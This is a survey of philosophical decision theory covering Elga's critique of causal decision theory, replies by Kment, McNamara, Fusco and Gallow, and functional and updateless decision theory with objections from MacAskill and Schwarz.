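In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) shows that the problem does not depend on any particular account of counterfactuals. EDT and the usual versions of CDT use a supposition rule, which turns your credences into the ones to use when supposing that you perform a given act. EDT uses credences conditional on the act, and Gibbard and Harper use credences in counterfactuals. Elga assumes only that the resulting credences obey the laws of probability and give the supposed act probability 1.

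He then adds a Newcomb problem with the same acts and the same initial credences. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount, M, to you, and keeping your hand down is worth a small amount, T. H corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and keeping your hand down to taking both boxes. You cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so a two-boxer should keep their hand down.

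Write R for your credences on the supposition that you raise your hand, and N for your credences on the supposition that you do not. Elga's argument comes down to a chain of inequalities:

R(D) ≤ R(H) ≤ N(H) ≤ N(not-D)

For the first step, suppose you raise your hand. If D is true, the state of the world in 1900 and D together entail that you raise it, so H is true as well. H is therefore at least as probable as D.

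The second step comes from two-boxing. Raising your hand is worth M × R(H), and keeping it down is worth M × N(H) + T. If R(H) were even slightly higher than N(H), a large enough M would make raising your hand the better act. For example, if the difference were 0.01 and M were $1,000,000, raising your hand would add $10,000 in expected prize money, which outweighs a T of $1,000. So if a rule recommends keeping your hand down no matter how large M is, it must make R(H) no greater than N(H).

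For the last step, suppose you keep your hand down. H and D together entail that you raise it, so they cannot both be true. D is therefore false whenever H is true, which makes not-D at least as probable as H.

In Betting on the Laws, affirming D has an expected value of R(D), and denying it has an expected value of N(not-D). Affirming D is better only if R(D) is greater than N(not-D), which the chain rules out.

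Only the middle step depends on two-boxing, and EDT rejects it. If your credence in D is 0.98 whichever act you perform, then under EDT, R(D) is 0.98 and N(not-D) is 0.02. R(H) is at least 0.98 and N(H) is at most 0.02, so EDT recommends raising your hand in both problems.

A causal decision theorist must therefore stop insisting on affirming D, stop two-boxing when the prize depends on H, or stop using one supposition rule for both problems. Elga thinks all three options are viable but wishes he did not have to choose.

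Few causalists choose the first. Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that if the laws merely summarise what happens, your present act may influence what they are. Accepting this idea does not change the ordinary Newcomb problem, but it requires us to reject Ahmed's stipulation that your answer has no such influence.

### Letting the remote past vary

Dorr's account of counterfactuals, which keeps the laws and lets the remote past differ slightly, leads to the second option. On this account, H depends counterfactually on whether you raise your hand, so you should raise it. The account still supports taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because it lets only microscopic details of history vary, and yesterday's prediction and a million dollars in banknotes are not microscopic.

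Kment answers with a second bet on the laws, which has the same payoffs as Betting on the Past. Raising your hand replaces Bet 1, and keeping it down replaces Bet 2. You get the better payoff for your act if the laws of nature, combined with the state our world was in yesterday, necessitate keeping your hand down. "The state our world was in yesterday" refers to our world's state even when we discuss other worlds, so only a difference in the laws could change whether this condition is met. On Dorr's account, the laws would not have differed if you had acted otherwise, so according to CDT, raising your hand is worth $9 more than keeping it down. But if you are certain of determinism, you are certain to lose $1 by raising it and to win $1 by keeping it down.

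Schwarz's objection to the word "actual" applies to this bet too, since our confidence about who wins may come from a different reading of the condition. Gallow's bet avoids the ambiguity by specifying the initial state of the universe, but the agent must then know that state exactly. Dorr thinks we should not trust our judgements about such outlandish situations. This is a fair reply to Gallow's bet but a weaker one to Kment's, because Kment's agent only has to be certain of determinism.

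### Ignoring what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson keep the small miracles but have you ignore any outcome you know would require a breach of the laws. You then scale up your credences in the remaining outcomes until they add up to 1, and calculate as usual. In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 could win $10 only through a breach, which leaves only the outcome where P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Bet 2 could lose $10 only through a breach, so it is worth $1.

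In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a fallible predictor can be wrong without any breach of the laws, so you ignore no outcome and should take both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson do not settle how sure you must be that an outcome requires a breach before you ignore it. They consider requiring certainty, knowledge, or a high credence such as 0.99. If high credence is enough and you are 98% confident that two-boxing could win you $1,001,000 only through a breach, they think it may be indeterminate whether you should take both boxes.

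In later work, they acknowledge that their rule does not give the right answer in Betting on the Laws, and they propose two possible additions: adopting an account of counterfactuals that allows impossible worlds, or denying that the law bet is a genuine decision. Kment objects to using separate repairs for such similar problems, and he has a case that neither repair handles. In it, someone tossed a biased coin yesterday, and your credence that it landed heads is 0.4. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws necessitate keeping your hand down. Raising your hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.

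You are certain of determinism, so if you raise your hand, P is false and you have a 40% chance of winning. If you keep it down, P is true and you have a 60% chance. But the laws allow you to win or lose either way, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule ignores neither outcome and, by Kment's calculation, recommends raising your hand. They could get the right figures by treating a win through P and a win through the coin as different outcomes, but they distinguish outcomes only where you care about the difference, and here you care only about the dollar.

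An argument by Toby Solomon, which Elga adapts, presents a more general difficulty. Causalists usually hold fixed everything outside your influence, and both the state of the world in 1900 and the laws are outside it. If so, supposing an act should leave your credences in H and D unchanged. The first and last steps of Elga's chain then give:

Cr(D) ≤ Cr(H) ≤ 1 − Cr(D)

This is possible only if your credence in D is 0.5 or less, so nobody who is confident of a deterministic theory can hold both the past and the laws fixed in this way. Sandgren and Williamson remove some cells from the decision table, but the columns of their initial table are supposed to be independent of the act, and no choice of columns can make both H and D independent of it.

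### Joyce's denial that dominance applies

In his 2016 review of Ahmed's book, the decision theorist James Joyce denies that Betting on the Past calls for dominance reasoning, because the payoffs depend on a hypothesis that itself settles what Alice does. If determinism is true in that case, then whatever Alice does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. Joyce does not think that determinism abolishes choice in general. When you are deciding whether to take an umbrella, you can use the columns "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open. The columns in the ordinary Newcomb problem also leave both acts open, so Joyce still takes both boxes there.

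Joyce's readers draw different conclusions from this. Elga treats it as a reason to reject the two-boxer's argument when the prize depends on H. Both Kment and Fusco (in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*) take Joyce to mean that you should decide as though determinism were false, which makes Bet 1 the better bet after all.

Kment has a strong objection to the second reading. Suppose you have a very high credence in determinism. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you ignore the possibility that determinism is true, you will bet against it to win a dollar. Sandgren and Williamson also ask why merely caring about a deterministic hypothesis should stop you from facing a decision, when a determinist can easily decide whether to take an umbrella.

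### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment thinks you should give no weight to possibilities that conflict with facts you are certain you cannot affect, including the laws. He evaluates each act on the assumption that all the facts outside your influence are compatible with it. His theory gives the same values as EDT if you are certain that those facts settle what you do, and the same values as CDT if you are certain that they leave every act open. If you are unsure, it gives a weighted average of the two.

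On this theory, the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether you think your act is predetermined. Suppose you are 99% sure that the prediction is correct and 50% sure that the million is there. If you are certain that the past and the laws make one of your acts 99.99% likely but do not guarantee it, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are instead certain that they do guarantee it, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

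Kment accepts the jump. Once you are certain that your act is predetermined, assuming that you can take one box amounts to assuming that you will, which is strong evidence that the million is there. This explains the jump, but the advice is still odd, because on this advice two people who trust the predictor equally should take different numbers of boxes if only one of them is a determinist. Fischer's distinction between inerrant and infallible predictors had a similar result.

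Kment does not always recommend affirming D either. Suppose your credence is 0.6 that D is true and your denial of it is predetermined, 0.1 that D is true and your affirmation is predetermined, and 0.3 that D is false and both answers are open. To evaluate affirming D, you exclude the first possibility, which leaves a credence of 0.25 that you would be right. To evaluate denying it, you exclude the second, which leaves a credence of one third. Kment therefore recommends denying D, even though your credence in it is 0.7. He finds this plausible on reflection, but in his example your credence in D is the same whichever answer you give, so you would expect your denial to be right only 30% of the time.

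### Changing the rule with the problem

McNamara thinks the mistake is to hold the same things fixed in every context. He borrows an example from Dorr in which a philosopher called Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred and Frank would have spent his career defending something false. This conditional seems clearly false in a debate about whether the law is true, and McNamara thinks this is because the debate leads us to hold the law fixed.

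One reply is to evaluate acts while holding fixed the answer to the question that the decision problem raises. The possible answers must be outside your influence and compatible with every act, and each answer together with an act must determine the payoff. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether D is true, so you should affirm it. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so you should take both boxes.

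Betting on the Past raises two questions, whether P is true and whether D is true. Bet 1 is better if you hold fixed the answer to the first, but Bet 2 is better if you hold fixed the answer to the second, because when D is true Bet 2 wins $1 and Bet 1 loses $1. You cannot hold both answers fixed, since P and D together rule out Bet 1. McNamara therefore holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which here is nothing, so his theory agrees with EDT and recommends Bet 2.

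Elga briefly considered letting the supposition rule vary, but saw no obvious general way to specify how. McNamara offers one, though he also gives up the two-boxer's verdict in the problem about the past. His case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem depends on the problem raising only one question. But in a version that Kment discusses, the laws guarantee that the prediction is correct. Whether those laws hold is a question that meets all of McNamara's conditions, so this version seems to raise a second question, and combining the two in his way would favour taking one box.

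Fusco tries to keep both of the verdicts that conflict in Elga's proof. As you start to favour an act, you become more confident that the laws predicted it, so your credences may develop differently in the two problems even if they started out the same. Elga's proof requires you to use the same credences in both problems, and Fusco argues that by the time you act, you don't. But she also holds that keeping your hand down is better in the problem about H however your credences develop. If so, the middle step of Elga's chain applies to the credences you end up with in Betting on the Laws, and denying D is still at least as good as affirming it.

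Gallow holds both the past and the laws fixed by rejecting the standard principle of counterfactual logic that if two things would have been the case, so would anything they jointly entail. On this view, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same and no miracle would have occurred, but it does not follow that you would have chosen as you actually did. CDT then recommends the sensible bet on the laws and on the initial conditions, and it still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, your credences on supposing an act no longer obey the ordinary laws of probability, which Elga's proof and Solomon's argument both assume they do. Gallow's theory also leaves open whether, if you had chosen differently, either the initial conditions would have been different or a miracle would have occurred, so it gives no clear advice about a bet on that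 disjunction.

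## Past predictions in functional and updateless decision theory

Causalists disagree about what to hold fixed when you suppose that you perform a different act. A group of theories developed mostly outside academic philosophy instead changes what you suppose. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out an early one in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), in response to Nozick's question of why one-boxers ignore dominance in Newcomb's problem if they follow it elsewhere.

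Yudkowsky's comparison case resembles Price and Liu's smoking gene, but the habit is chewing gum, the danger is throat abscesses, and the gum gives some protection against them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is obviously the better choice, although it is evidence that you have the gene.

A follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because her resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, since no resolution affects her genes. A two-boxer can accept both claims, because they concern what to do before the prediction. Timeless decision theory goes further and treats the decision itself as the output of an abstract computation. The predictor's forecast depends on that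 output and the gene does not, so on this theory you should take one box and chew the gum.

### The rule, and what it holds fixed

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give its rule as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is your credences, x is what you have observed, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. V is the value of the outcome, E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the act a with the highest expected value. The "do" operation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable, recalculates everything downstream of it in the diagram, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT can apply it to the variable for your physical act, while FDT applies it to the variable for the output of your decision procedure.

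Suppose that yesterday the predictor ran a copy of your procedure, with a 1% chance of getting the wrong result. If the procedure's output is set to "one box", you take one box today, the copy most likely produced "one box" yesterday, and the million is there with probability 0.99. If the output is set to "both boxes", that probability is 0.01. The expected values are therefore the same as on EDT, and FDT recommends one box.

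Your act, the copy's output, the prediction and the contents of the opaque box vary between the two suppositions. The $1,000, the predictor's error rate, the rule for filling the box and anything else that does not depend on your procedure stay fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that you cannot cause the past prediction, but they reject the two-boxer's premise that you should hold fixed whatever you cannot cause. They compare you and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, both depend on that function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They think imagining that you take both boxes while the prediction stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336.

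Functional decision theory faces a difficulty because a function could not have had a different output. Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that if your procedure f gives b on problem x, then to consider c you must ask what would happen in the impossible case where f(x) is c. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that followers of CDT have a similar problem in a deterministic world, where only one act is possible. The comparison is partly fair, but a small miracle breaks only a law of nature, and we can describe a world that contains one without contradiction.

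Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a journal, develops this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a mathematical proof, anything follows from an impossible supposition. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that your procedure recommended both boxes would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. He asks why you should not instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for finding out what depends on a procedure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes FDT's counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined", and tries to get similar behaviour from ordinary Bayesian beliefs about how alike agents are.

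### Is this control over the past?

*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a case with no predictor. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, place the two of you far apart and give you identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, since nothing you do causally affects your copy. Carlsmith finds this "totally crazy", because your copy will do whatever you do, so if you send the million you will receive one. You can even make a sentence appear on your copy's whiteboard by writing it on yours.

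Neal's point that you might be the simulation does not help CDT here, because whichever twin you are, the million you send goes to the other one.

If the copying happened on Monday and you choose on Friday, the case concerns control over the past. Your state on Monday and the program already determine what you will do. Yet if you send the money on Friday, it will always have been true that Monday's state leads to sending it. Someone could run a stored copy of that state and watch it do the same. Carlsmith thinks you control the past here in about the sense in which anyone in a deterministic world controls the future, though he does not call this changing the past.

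One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that he rules out too few outcomes. He excludes those where the twins choose differently because they are impossible, but the twins' program also makes one of the two matching outcomes impossible. This is the old problem of choice under determinism, and FDT addresses it by having the agent suppose that the program produces the impossible output anyway.

Soares thinks the apparent magic comes from the word "you". The earlier prediction contains your decision procedure, which is much smaller than the whole person. A predictor may easily work out whether you would take one box while having no idea what picture you would draw. Soares says that he personally does not control the past. His decision procedure controls what happens after anything carries it out, and some things carry it out before he does. It controls nothing that happens before it is first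 carried out.

Carlsmith still identifies with the whole person, and he and Soares agree that much of this is verbal. But the limit in Soares's last step is more than verbal, because Ahmed's bet can be about a time before anything had carried out Alice's procedure.

### FDT and Betting on the Past

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Ahmed's bet. Their closest case is a version of Death in Damascus, set in a deterministic world where Death predicts your movements from a detailed observation of the world's past state. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city you choose. FDT recommends staying, since you die either way and staying saves you $1,000. But in this case it is Death's prediction that depends on your procedure, whereas Ahmed's bet involves no predictor, only the past state itself.

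In an online discussion of the bet among people who work on these theories, one participant answers that an agent using updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, takes Bet 2. Another explains how Alice could make P true by comparing her to a program, which cannot alter its own code but determines what the code computes. Alice likewise determines what the past state leads to without changing that state. The person who raised the case had suspected that she would lose this influence if the bet concerned the birth of the universe, but on this explanation the date of the past state makes no difference.

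This argument is good when P says that the past state causes or entails Bet 2. It also offers a new way to resolve the conflict between the past and the laws, since Alice can hold both fixed and vary what they jointly entail. It does not apply to Schwarz's preferred, stricter wording, in which P only lists possible ancient states.

None of these papers works through the strict version, so the following argument is derived from their rule. Suppose Alice's procedure outputs Bet 1. Nothing computed that procedure 10,000 years ago, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition the ancient state does not depend on it. The state and the list therefore stay the same, and Alice's credence in P is the same c for both bets. FDT then recommends Bet 1, as CDT does, and Alice is certain to lose if she is certain of the laws.

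But Yudkowsky and Soares also want the imagined world to respect the laws of nature and logic otherwise. If the laws and the ancient state must still entail what they actually entail, a different act by Alice requires a different ancient state. P is then true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, and FDT recommends Bet 2. The rule does not specify which to change in the imagined world, the ancient state or its entailments. Until someone supplies the missing account of dependence, FDT has no definite answer to the strict version of the bet.

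### A past you have already seen

In Newcomb's problem, you do not know whether the predictor put the million in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put in the million only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that the million is there. EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because you would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

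FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000. It treats seeing the money as an input to your decision procedure and does not use it to revise your credences. Assuming you would take both boxes if you saw the million missing, the expected value is $990,010 if the procedure outputs "one box" on that input and $11,000 if it outputs "both boxes". Mackie suggested that Sam cannot sensibly skate for the injured boy's sake because he knows about the accident, but under FDT, such knowledge is not a reason to hold a prediction fixed.

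Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a case from Derek Parfit has the same structure. A driver will rescue you from the desert only if she foresees that you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. Many people judge this case differently and think you should pay, even though you have already had the ride by then.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, generalizes the principle. Under UDT, you should follow the policy that looks best given the credences you had before you made any observations. A policy specifies what to do in response to each possible observation. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the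 predictor asks for the money.

If the predictor never errs, the policies compare like this before the toss:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

Under UDT, you should therefore hand over the $100, even though you know that the coin landed tails and that you will get nothing for it. If the predictor is equally reliable about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

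A person who refuses can accept all these figures and still ask why a calculation that was right before the toss should guide her after it. Carlsmith is sympathetic to such policies but finds it "extremely unclear" from which state of knowledge we should evaluate them. If we choose an early enough state, we don't yet know that this predictor exists, and we would have to consider other possible predictors that reward people for refusing.

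### Bomb and blackmail

William MacAskill presents the best-known case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that you would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A note tells you that it predicted Right, and you can see the bomb.

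FDT recommends Left. If your procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb. Considered beforehand, a policy of taking Left saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, which is worth it unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But you can already see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the one with the highest payoff.

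Defenders reply that we should judge a decision theory by what its followers can expect before the prediction. The essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem once we grant that you and the predictor depend on the same procedure. Soares denies that the agents he defends pass up guaranteed payoffs. He says that if the driver in Parfit's case predicts accurately, being in the city without paying is not a real possibility, so nobody who pays gives up a sure $1,000.

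That answer helps less in Bomb. If someone sees the bomb and takes Left, the predictor was wrong and they will burn. A defence of taking Left has to appeal to the value of the policy beforehand, a standard MacAskill rejects.

Schwarz makes the same complaint using a case with lower stakes. A blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain never to face such a choice again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who can predict that you would refuse will mostly leave you alone. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that FDT makes people better off. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better, and FDT's followers do better only if we also count how seldom they are blackmailed.

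Even that advantage disappears in another of his cases. You know that having a child would make you miserable, and you think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the right choice under FDT were not to have children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under FDT you should have the child. A follower of CDT in your position stays childless and has a much better life.

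### Which predictors run your procedure?

Most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like a copy of their reasoning. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation, like the gum gene, and recommend taking both boxes. He also imagines a series of cases that starts with a simple physical cause of both your choice and the money, and gradually makes that cause more like an agent who predicts you. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

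He also doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system carries out. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but something different if the sign has the same meaning. So whether the predictor ran your procedure, and how many boxes you should take, could depend on how we choose to read the predictor's symbols.

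Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing against predictors who rely on traits such as nationality. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the reason for wanting the theory, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Two-boxing in these cases would bring FDT close to Neal's view that you should take both boxes against a statistical predictor and one against a simulator. Neal reaches this view using CDT, without having to suppose anything impossible.

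Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a way to compare predictors without asking whether they run the same procedure as you. In his causal diagram, the decision theory you follow affects the prediction, but your act does not. He asks which theory a policymaker should teach a whole population. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would foresee two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. When EDT recommends one box, CDT does better on average if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001. A predictor that uses only age, sex and education might be accurate today, but teaching people a different theory would not change its predictions, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better on average.

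The arrow in this model represents ordinary causation forward in time, from what people learn to what the predictor predicts. A two-boxer can therefore agree that we should teach people to take one box, and still take both when the boxes are in front of her.
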